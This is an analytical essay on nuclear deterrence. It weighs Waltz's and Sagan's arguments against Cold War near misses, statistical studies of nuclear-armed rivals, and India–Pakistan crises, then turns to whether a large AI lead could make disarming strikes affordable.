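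President Eisenhower refused. Sagan found no moral objection in his reasoning. Eisenhower doubted that war was inevitable, and he could not see what the United States would do after winning one. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954, describing a starving region without a government that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so these officers were considering war against a state that already had nuclear weapons. Waltz was therefore wrong to assume that a small arsenal would end all talk of attack. He was right about the outcome, since nobody attacked, but Eisenhower objected mainly to the aftermath of such a war, not to the damage a few Soviet bombs might do to American cities. Radford's warning does fit Waltz's theory in one respect, because even he assumed that a large Soviet arsenal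 would rule out a preventive war.

China's nuclear program prompted similar arguments. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike on Chinese nuclear sites was feasible and recommended considering nuclear weapons as well, while senior State Department officials expected China to remain cautious even with a bomb. In 1969 the Soviet military rehearsed bombing runs against mock Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Politburo did not approve an attack. These cases fit Sagan's division between officers and civilians less neatly, because civilians in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations were interested enough in a strike to ask Moscow to join it or at least accept it. They gave up largely because Moscow refused and might have retaliated. Sagan thinks an American nuclear alert helped restrain the Politburo in 1969. In both cases, fear of another nuclear power provided some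 of the deterrence that Waltz expected from China's own weapons.

Waltz replied that officers are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan conceded that this may be true of military intervention in general but argued that officers are more likely to recommend preventive war, and the American documents from 1953 and 1954 support him.

### Forces that are easier to destroy than they need to be

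Waltz believed that no state wants a fragile nuclear force and that warheads are easy to hide and move. But he also blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers building far more weapons than they needed. Sagan pointed out that these views are inconsistent, because if fuzzy thinking can lead states to build too many weapons, it can also lead them to protect their weapons badly.

Sagan gave several reasons to expect this. Concrete shelters and camouflage compete for money with aircraft and missiles, which officers value more. New ways of basing weapons often require new units, which existing units resist. Officers who expect to strike first see little need to protect their weapons from an enemy's first strike. And people rarely change a procedure that seems to work, so a nuclear force may not discover a flaw until the enemy attacks.

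In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers, planned to move them to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union in a crisis. The plan followed routines from the Second World War, when the air force had not faced air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. Air Force rules also required the command to crowd the buildings on each base together to save money on pipes and roads. Albert Wohlstetter and other RAND analysts showed that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on these overseas bases. Officers at the command resisted the finding, partly because they feared embarrassment before Congress and outside interference in their operations. According to Sagan, the command changed its plans only after the analysts bypassed it and briefed senior Air Force leaders. It then relied on bases in the United States and on refueling in the air.

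The Navy's leaders initially opposed missile submarines, which were the safest American nuclear forces for decades. Senior officers feared that the Polaris missile would take money from traditional ships and wanted the Strategic Air Command to pay for it. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. The program's supporters inside the Navy had to get the backing of the Killian Committee, a group of civilian advisers. The Air Force was just as slow to adopt long-range missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, ranked them sixth among the weapons he wanted, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

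The United States eventually got a survivable force, as Waltz's theory predicts. But this took civilians with enough knowledge and authority to overrule the military services, and Sagan doubted that every new nuclear state would have them.

Routines can also reveal a force that its owners have tried to hide. In 1962 the Kremlin wanted to keep its missile deployment in Cuba secret, but construction crews built the sites as they did at home. American analysts recognized the Star of David pattern of the air defense batteries and the slash marks on the missile pads. They also found missile silos in the Soviet Union by looking for triple security fences and for access roads with curves wide enough for long missiles. The fences made theft and sabotage harder, but they also made the weapons easier to target.

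The Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific had a worse problem. Their base at Petropavlovsk communicated through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. The navy considered those waters safe, so it left many of the messages unencrypted. It also posted a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. In the early 1970s the crew of the American submarine *Halibut* found the cable and tapped it. Sagan writes that the messages revealed the missile submarines' patrol plans and allowed the United States to trail each submarine with an attack submarine. The Soviet General Staff went on using the cable until an American spying for Moscow revealed the tap.

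This is Sagan's most damaging case against Waltz because it concerns forces that are supposed to be the hardest to find. It also shows a gap in Waltz's requirement that a force must appear survivable to an attacker. The possible attacker knew the submarines were exposed, but the Soviet Union believed they were safe and so had no reason to fix the problem. However, the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and following submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking all of them at once.

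Sagan also used a case from conventional war. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and its leaders thought this would deter an attack. But its air force parked most of the planes wingtip to wingtip and ended its dawn patrols at 7:30 every morning. The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7:45, when the patrol planes had landed to refuel and the crews were at breakfast.

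China took much longer to build a secure force than Waltz's theory suggests. It tested a bomb in 1964 but did not have a dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s, even though it fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and faced nuclear threats afterwards. Technical problems and the Cultural Revolution caused part of the delay. Sagan adds that the officers in charge of the missiles asked for more missiles but did not push to protect them better. Serious efforts to camouflage missiles and base them in caves began only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975. The submarine missile program lagged behind the land-based ones, which had more powerful supporters.

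China's nuclear force was vulnerable for about a decade and a half, as Sagan would expect, yet nobody attacked it. Waltz would explain this by saying that Soviet leaders could not be sure of finding every missile. If he is right, a badly protected force can still deter an attack, and the failures Sagan describes matter less than they first appear.

### Normal accidents

For his third requirement, Sagan turned to Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous technologies. Perrow begins with an everyday example, summarized in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, of someone trying to get to a job interview. The person breaks the coffee pot and locks the car keys inside. The neighbor's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but together they make the person miss the interview.

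Perrow argued that serious accidents become inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to fix problems. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways its operators can follow. A nuclear plant has both features, so a fault can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

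Nuclear forces have both features. Their warning and command networks are necessarily complex, and a force that must retaliate promptly is tightly coupled by design. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the more hopeful high reliability theory, which holds that organizations can run dangerous technology very safely if they add backups, learn from mistakes and train their members in a strong culture of safety. In a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, Sagan acknowledged that high reliability theorists do not naively assume people are perfectly rational. But he thought they underestimated politics inside the organization. Some leaders care most about safety, while others care more about output, promotion or the size of their unit.

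### October 1962

Sagan's best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. At its start, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. At 4 a.m. on October 26, it launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test, with no further orders from Washington, according to the passage of *The Limits of Safety* quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads and mistaken the test for an attack. Michael Krepon, who wrote the post, notes that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. The lapse was serious, but it was probably less likely to start a war then than it would be today.

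At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers broke the safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so they could launch them on their own. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, says the launch-enabling equipment and codes were all in the silo, so one person could have fired an armed missile. Sagan writes that when investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the rigging from higher authorities.

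The Air Force recounts the episode with some pride in a base history, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022). The head of the Strategic Air Command ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles. Boeing's technicians had not finished testing them, so his airmen had to "kluge the system". Andrus later said that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". This was a dangerous form of goal displacement, because his men got the missiles on alert, as his superiors wanted, by defeating safeguards against unauthorized launch.

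On October 28, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a real satellite came over the horizon. Overlapping radars that could have contradicted the report were out of operation. The office that normally gave notice of passing satellites had been busy with other crisis work. Officers learned the alarm was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Each fault alone would have mattered little, and nobody had planned for all of them at once, so the incident closely follows Perrow's pattern.

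### How safeguards cause accidents

Engineers usually protect a system by adding backups. This works well if the backups fail independently, but they may share a hidden weakness. On November 24, 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost all its links to the air defense headquarters, and so to the missile warning radars. The links were supposed to take independent routes, so losing them all at once looked like an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the links ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

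Simple arithmetic shows how much a common-mode failure like this matters. Suppose two lines are each down 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 1 time in 10,000. If they also share a relay station that is down 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. A third line through the same station lowers it only to about 10 in 10,000. In general, with *n* lines that each fail with probability *p* and a shared fault with probability *c*, the chance of losing them all is

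c + (1 − c)pⁿ,

which never falls below *c* however many lines the engineers add.

A backup can also create a new danger, as the bomber flights over Thule, Greenland, did. Thule had one of the main missile warning radars. If its link went dead, commanders could not tell a broken line from a destroyed base, so the air defense command installed sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of warning and kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. A bomber near Thule had proved useful in 1961, when its crew radioed the base and confirmed that nobody had attacked.

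But the bombers carried thermonuclear weapons. On January 21, 1968, one of the bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, though the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says the weapons' design at the time could not guarantee this. A nuclear explosion would have set off the sensors, cut the radio link to the base and silenced the bomber, just as a Soviet attack on Thule would have. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters had foreseen this. Civilians ended the routine flights in 1968, but the command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises, even though an unarmed aircraft could have kept watch equally well.

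Sagan thinks organizations keep adding safeguards partly because leaders need to be seen acting after an accident, and partly because new equipment gives some unit more money and autonomy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American experts were calling for more guards at nuclear sites, he extended the argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Each new guard might be a traitor who knows the defenses, guards may slacken because they count on one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments prove only that governments should choose the number carefully, since extra guards could still bring a large net benefit.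 Technical backups can also bring a net benefit, as the bomber near Thule showed in 1961.

### Slow learning

Sagan explains why organizations are often slow to learn from near misses, which lets these problems persist. After an accident, senior leaders prefer to blame the operator because this clears them and firing someone is cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents. A strong military culture can further impede learning if members care more about the unit's reputation than about what outsiders or internal critics tell them.

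In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 went off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. The Air Force decided to use a safer route but had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route throughout the missile crisis. Sagan found that during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973, American commands repeated many of the dangerous practices of 1962. On November 9, 1979, as in the Moorestown alarm 17 years earlier, an exercise tape on a warning computer looked like a real attack, this time a full-scale Soviet one. The Air Force sent up several planes, including the president's airborne command post, which took off without him.

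The response also shows that organizations can learn. Officers checked the satellites and radars and ended the alert within six minutes, and the government then built a separate site for running test tapes. But in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. The new site had removed one cause of false alarms, but a single fault could still mislead several command posts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

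### Waltz's answers

Waltz's main reply was that deterrence does not require leaders to calculate finely. They only need to care about the damage they would suffer, and the damage from a nuclear war is obvious to anyone. This is a good answer when a leader makes the decision, as when Eisenhower and the Politburo turned down preventive war. It is a weak answer to the events of October 1962, because Kennedy did not know that his own forces were launching a missile from California or bypassing the controls in Montana, and the officers involved did not want a nuclear war either.

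Waltz's point that small forces are easier to control is stronger. Perrow's theory supports it, since a few bombs in a guarded store are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Sagan even recommended that the United States and Russia become more like some new nuclear states, with very small arsenals and warheads kept under civilian control and stored apart from their missiles.

But small arsenals have their own dangers. United Nations inspectors found Iraq's bomb design so unstable that one said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Neighboring enemies have only minutes to judge a warning, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had hours in the bomber age. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill him may let subordinates decide when to fire. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers advance authority to launch chemical and biological weapons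 at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad. After one large explosion in the same war, someone announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". American bombs also set off an ammunition bunker near Basra with such force that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington about it.

Waltz's conditions therefore conflict in a small state. A state that keeps all its warheads in one depot can control them but gives an enemy a single target. Scattering them among mobile crews who can fire without contacting the capital makes them harder to destroy, but the leader must then trust more people. Waltz doubted that even civil unrest would lead to nuclear use and asked, "Who would they aim at?" Sagan replied that an accident can happen without anyone choosing a target. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with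 a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometers across China because he thought the weapons program needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

Waltz's last reply is that none of these failures led to nuclear war. Chatham House, a research institute in London, observed in a 2014 study of near misses that many people, particularly in nuclear-armed countries, take this record as proof that deterrence works. The record is too weak to prove that. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 82 percent. Even if the risk were 14 percent each time, that chance would be about 5 percent. We would also expect the same record if the true risk were close to zero. Sagan's documents establish that safeguards failed, but not how close the remaining ones came to failing,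 which we would need to know to judge how lucky the world was.

Sagan wrote in the closing lines of *The Limits of Safety* that the American forces had been less successful than people knew but more successful than anyone should have expected (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Others doubt that choosing between the two accident theories is the right way to judge such systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) found the lessons of high reliability research of limited use for complex, high-risk technology and called for studying safety as a property of the whole system.

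### What they agree on

Waltz and Sagan both believe that governments want to avoid nuclear war, that a secure second-strike force is a powerful deterrent, and that the superpowers built far more weapons than they needed. Both also favored smaller arsenals. In the 2010 exchange that The National Interest's *A TNI Classic* recalls, Waltz called reductions prudent but opposed Sagan's goal of abolition. Waltz had also acknowledged in 1986 that a theory of international politics sometimes needs a theory of the state, just as a theory of markets sometimes needs a theory of the firm. Sagan presented his work as filling that gap in Waltz's theory.

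Marc Trachtenberg, who reviewed the joint book for The National Interest, thought Sagan had conceded too much. If the only problem is that organizations manage nuclear weapons badly, then a world of well-managed arsenals would be as stable as Waltz claimed. Trachtenberg believed that governments would still play a dangerous game of nerves even if their weapons were perfectly managed.

Knopf suggests that both theories can be right. Most governments may behave as Waltz expects most of the time, while organizational failures explain the exceptions. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knopf quotes, argued that correctly predicting peace 99.5 percent of the time would be a triumph for a social science theory, but the remaining 0.5 percent could include a nuclear war.

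## What the record of nuclear-armed rivals shows

Feaver's 99.5 percent was an illustration, but political scientists have tried to measure the real effect of nuclear weapons, mostly by comparing pairs of states that have them with pairs that don't. They disagree about the result, partly because they have so few cases. Their findings matter here because AI can erode the conditions for peace only if those conditions held in the first place.

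### Comparing pairs of states

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states. He found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in minor disputes. Waltz would predict the drop in wars. The extra risk-taking fits the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less reason to avoid a small conventional one.

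Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less belligerent in small disputes. Earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight. A ratio that large usually comes from the method. If one group in the data has no wars, a standard regression has no finite best estimate of the effect and can produce almost any enormous number. Bell and Miller's result doesn't rule out an effect on war, since even a large one is hard to detect in so few pairs.

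Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored the conflict between each pair of states in each year from 1954 to 2010, using a scale of 0 (no dispute) to 6 (the deadliest wars).

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
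| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs look far more violent than other pairs partly because most of the others, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Many nuclear pairs, such as the allies France and Britain, also have nothing to fight about, and 25 of the 44 had no conflict at all. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54 over 21 years, so they account for roughly a quarter of all the conflict in the bottom row with less than 2 percent of its pair-years. Any finding about nuclear pairs therefore depends heavily on how the researcher handles India and Pakistan.

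The risk of conflict may also lead states to acquire nuclear weapons, because governments in dangerous regions have more reason to build them. Researchers who account for this by first estimating which states will decide to build nuclear weapons find that the weapons raise a country's diplomatic status but barely change how likely it is to fight.

Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data without assuming that all pairs of states are alike. He found that Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear states start more disputes was fragile, but he found robust evidence that other states are less likely to target a nuclear state. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to serious violence, although crises were about as common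 as before. Both results support a modest version of Waltz's theory, in which nuclear weapons protect their owner but do not end its disputes.

Other studies suggest that nuclear-armed rivals shift to other kinds of conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, such as arming a rival's enemies. They found that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared nuclear pairs with one another and found many more militarized disputes where the nuclear balance was stable. In his model, a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides fear that it could escalate. This is a problem for Waltz, who wanted the secure forces that remove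 the temptation. He accepted that limited wars would continue, but he hoped that nuclear weapons would reduce the need for conventional arms. They did not do so in Cold War Europe, where both alliances spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack, as *Conflicts that leave something to chance* points out.

### An India and Pakistan without two arsenals

To avoid irrelevant comparisons, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved if they had not both had nuclear weapons. They took other pairs of states with a violent history, in which at most one state was nuclear, and weighted them so that their combined record roughly matched that of India and Pakistan before 1990, which they treat as the year Pakistan acquired the bomb. The best match was 56.5 percent Egypt and Israel, 32.4 percent Greece and Turkey, and about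 11 percent two Latin American pairs. After 1990, conflict stayed about level in the weighted combination but jumped between India and Pakistan.

The same method showed no increase in conflict between China and India after 1988, when India acquired the bomb by the study's dating. Conflict between the United States and North Korea after 2006 was lower than in the blend, though the study had only four years of data. The paradox therefore appeared in one of the three cases.

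Conflict had been expected to rise in two rivalries, India's with Pakistan and North Korea's with the United States. The game theorist Robert Powell had argued that nuclear weapons help a weaker state that cares more about the issue in dispute, as Pakistan does about Kashmir. India hesitates to use its larger army because a desperate Pakistan might turn to nuclear weapons, so Pakistan can risk a small fight that it would otherwise lose. This is nearly the reverse of Snyder's reasoning, in which states count on a small fight not escalating. North Korea also fits Powell's description, but its conflict with the United States did not rise.

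Even the Indian and Pakistani result is open to doubt. A rebellion that began in Indian-ruled Kashmir in the late 1980s, before Pakistan had the bomb by this dating, could explain much of the jump. The method can't separate the effects of two changes that came so close together.

### Kargil

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war in 1999, a year after the political scientist Devin Hagerty called it an ironclad law that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other". Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, recounts how Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. For almost two months Indian troops attacked the posts and Indian jets bombed them. More than 1,000 soldiers died, enough to meet the usual definition of a war.

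India kept its forces on its own side of the line throughout. It also prepared tanks and artillery for a counteroffensive farther south, and Prime Minister Atal Vajpayee told Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use "any weapon in our arsenal". In July Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for why the Kargil conflict did not become a full-scale war. But India's army chief, V. P. Malik, said his forces stayed on their side of the Line of Control mainly because the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a political scientist, replied that world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an upcoming election, so Pakistan's bomb must have. He admitted that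 he was inferring this without clear public statements. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

Sagan focuses on the Pakistani army, whose planners paid close attention to achieving surprise and little to how India and other governments would react. Senior officers believed that the nuclear balance made the incursion safe. At the height of the fighting, army leaders insisted there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was "trying to avoid nuclear war". It is unclear how much they had told him beforehand. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the bomb encouraged the army at all. If that were true, the incursion would no longer be an example of the stability-instability paradox, though Sagan's argument that the army planned poorly would still hold.

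India and Pakistan also drew dangerous lessons. India's government concluded that its threats to escalate had forced Pakistan out, while the military rulers who succeeded Sharif in Pakistan said he had lost his nerve. Each side could therefore expect the other to back down next time.

### From the 2001–02 standoff to May 2025

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the border and kept them there for most of 2002. Pakistan mobilized as well, but neither invaded. Waltz's supporters can count this as a success for deterrence, but nuclear weapons were only one of several reasons for restraint. The Indian army needed weeks to get into position, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and American diplomats time to intervene.

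India has since become more willing to use force. It did not attack after the Mumbai massacre of 2008. In 2016 its soldiers raided across the Line of Control, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan itself. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-ruled Kashmir. India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on May 7, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998, but describes India raising the intensity over these last three crises.

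In 2001 Sagan warned about Indian plans to bomb Pakistani air bases with conventional weapons. Such raids could damage Pakistan's nuclear command and make its leaders fear losing their nuclear weapons unless they fired them, a danger that Indian writers on limited war had not discussed. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that oversees the nuclear arsenal. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Waltz's theory explains why the fighting did not escalate to nuclear war, but it gives little reason to expect a government to bomb targets so close to a rival's nuclear command. Nobody outside Pakistan knows how its officers interpreted the strikes.

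South Asia also offers evidence on Waltz's physical requirements. Pakistan tried to hide its M-11 missiles, but its construction crews built wide-curving roads and roundabouts outside special garages at Sargodha, much as Soviet crews had done at their silos. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Accidents do happen, as Sagan predicted, but Waltz would expect a government with nothing to gain from war to show the patience Pakistan did.

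### Attacks on nuclear programs

Sagan found support for preventive war in South Asia too. In the early 1980s senior Indian officers recommended attacking Kahuta, where Pakistan was enriching uranium, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rejected the plan. In late 1986 India began Brasstacks, a military exercise with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks near the Pakistani border. Hagerty thought Pakistan had misread an ordinary exercise. Sagan argues that India's army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy the nuclear program. The commander of India's western army later wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi knew nothing of such a plan. The evidence about Sundarji is weaker than the American documents from the 1950s because it relies on his colleagues' later recollections.

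Gandhi considered an attack in January 1987, when he feared that Pakistan might start a war. Sundarji claimed that India could protect its cities from retaliation but could not explain how. A defense official argued that the two countries "have already fought their last war", and Gandhi decided not to attack. As in Eisenhower's case, a general recommended attacking, as Sagan would have predicted, but the civilian leader decided against it, as Waltz would have predicted.

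Other governments have carried out such attacks, and their results offer a test of Waltz's view that they achieve little. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret program to enrich uranium. It ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. This is almost exactly what Waltz expected. Syria is a counterexample because it is not known to have rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to know what the government would otherwise have done.

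In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The raids did heavy damage, but Iran had already produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, and in the following months international inspectors could not verify where it was. Centrifuge halls are much easier to destroy than a few hundred kilograms of uranium that trucks can carry away, or the knowledge of how to build more centrifuges. Waltz was right that an attacker can rarely be sure it has destroyed a rival's whole nuclear program. But he gave too little weight to delaying the program, which may matter a great deal to a government that expects its rival to change or collapse.

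None of these targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea has had them since 2006 at the latest, and nobody has bombed its arsenal. Waltz's theory predicts this difference, though North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with artillery alone.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, at least two rival states have had nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the largest *p* that would still give the observed record a 5 percent chance:

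(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This shortcut is called the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases do not show that a treatment is harmless. For 77 years, the shortcut gives 3/77, or about 3.9 percent, and the exact formula gives 3.8 percent, so the record is compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 4 percent.

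That figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. But the record provides little evidence about whether the risk is 1 percent a year or 0.1 percent. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be 46 percent at the higher risk and 93 percent at the lower, so the record favors the lower by only about two to one. The difference matters because, over the next century, the higher risk implies a 63 percent chance of nuclear war and the lower about 10 percent.

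The assumptions are also generous. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and if it varies, the bound applies to the average over the whole period and does not limit the risk for next year. Neighboring years are not independent, because the same leaders, weapons and disputes carry over, so 77 years contain less information than 77 separate trials. And a large enough war would have left few people to do the calculation, so survivors will tend to find a peaceful record whatever the risk was.

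The evidence looks even weaker if we count crises. India and Pakistan have had six militarized crises since their 1998 tests: Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff, and those of 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Six trials are too few for the rule of three, which is meant for more than 30, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39 percent for the chance of nuclear war in each crisis.

Broader claims about peace among the great powers face a similar problem. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, said in *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* (Nautilus) that the belief that this peace will last lacks strong statistical support. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller pointed out in *What's preventing next world war?* (Mershon Center) that earlier periods were also relatively peaceful, and that one can't tell from a trend line whether a change is real or just normal variation.

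### What the archives could settle

Near misses are more common than wars, so they could reveal more about the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did. The other 59 occurred at a rate of about 0.8 a year. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk would be about 0.8 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 0.008 percent. The paper does not choose a figure, because some experts believe that many incidents came close and others that none has since 1945. Accounts also conflict over whether the captain of a Soviet submarine tried to ready his nuclear torpedo in 1962.

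Fuller Russian and Chinese records on such incidents would help most if they showed how far each false alarm or unauthorized act got and what stopped it. Waltz's confidence would be better supported if independent safeguards repeatedly caught the error with time to spare, and Sagan's view would be if often little remained but one officer's hunch or a lucky delay. For Kargil, Indian cabinet minutes could show whether ministers kept the army from crossing the Line of Control because of Pakistan's bomb, and Pakistani planning papers could show whether Pakistan's army had wanted the same operation before the country had nuclear weapons.

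The historian Francis Gavin has urged scholars of nuclear politics to look at documents instead of numbers, and two of the researchers he criticized defended statistical work in Good Authority. Statistics can't show why a leader held back, but documents can mislead too, because leaders may record reasons that make them look wise. The United States has also released far more about its nuclear mistakes than Pakistan or China has about theirs, so the short list of known near misses in those two countries is poor evidence that they have had few.

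## Would a large lead in AI end the power to retaliate? The two cases

During the Cuban missile crisis and the Kargil war, neither government could be sure of destroying all the other's nuclear weapons. Some writers expect a large AI lead to give one state that certainty. Others think the lagging state could keep its deterrent, often by simple means. No country has yet had such a lead, so the dispute is mostly about how much each side would have to spend and how quickly it could build what it needs.

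### The argument from cost

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sets out six requirements for a disarming strike in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). The attacker must prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. Its leaders must also overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible and that states have never managed it because it costs too much. If he is right, a fall in those costs could weaken deterrence.

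The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, a term from Cold War debates over missile defense. It compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other side pays to neutralize it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the other side would have to spend only ten cents.

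Suppose the lagging state buys 100 more missiles for $100 million. The table shows what the leading state would have to pay to stop them in Pimpale's example and in two variations added here.

| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $1 billion |
| $1 million | 1 | $100 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 10, because each missile releases nine convincing decoys | $100 million |

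Pimpale expects AI to lower these costs because aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units. Military equipment also requires more paperwork and staff with security clearances. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

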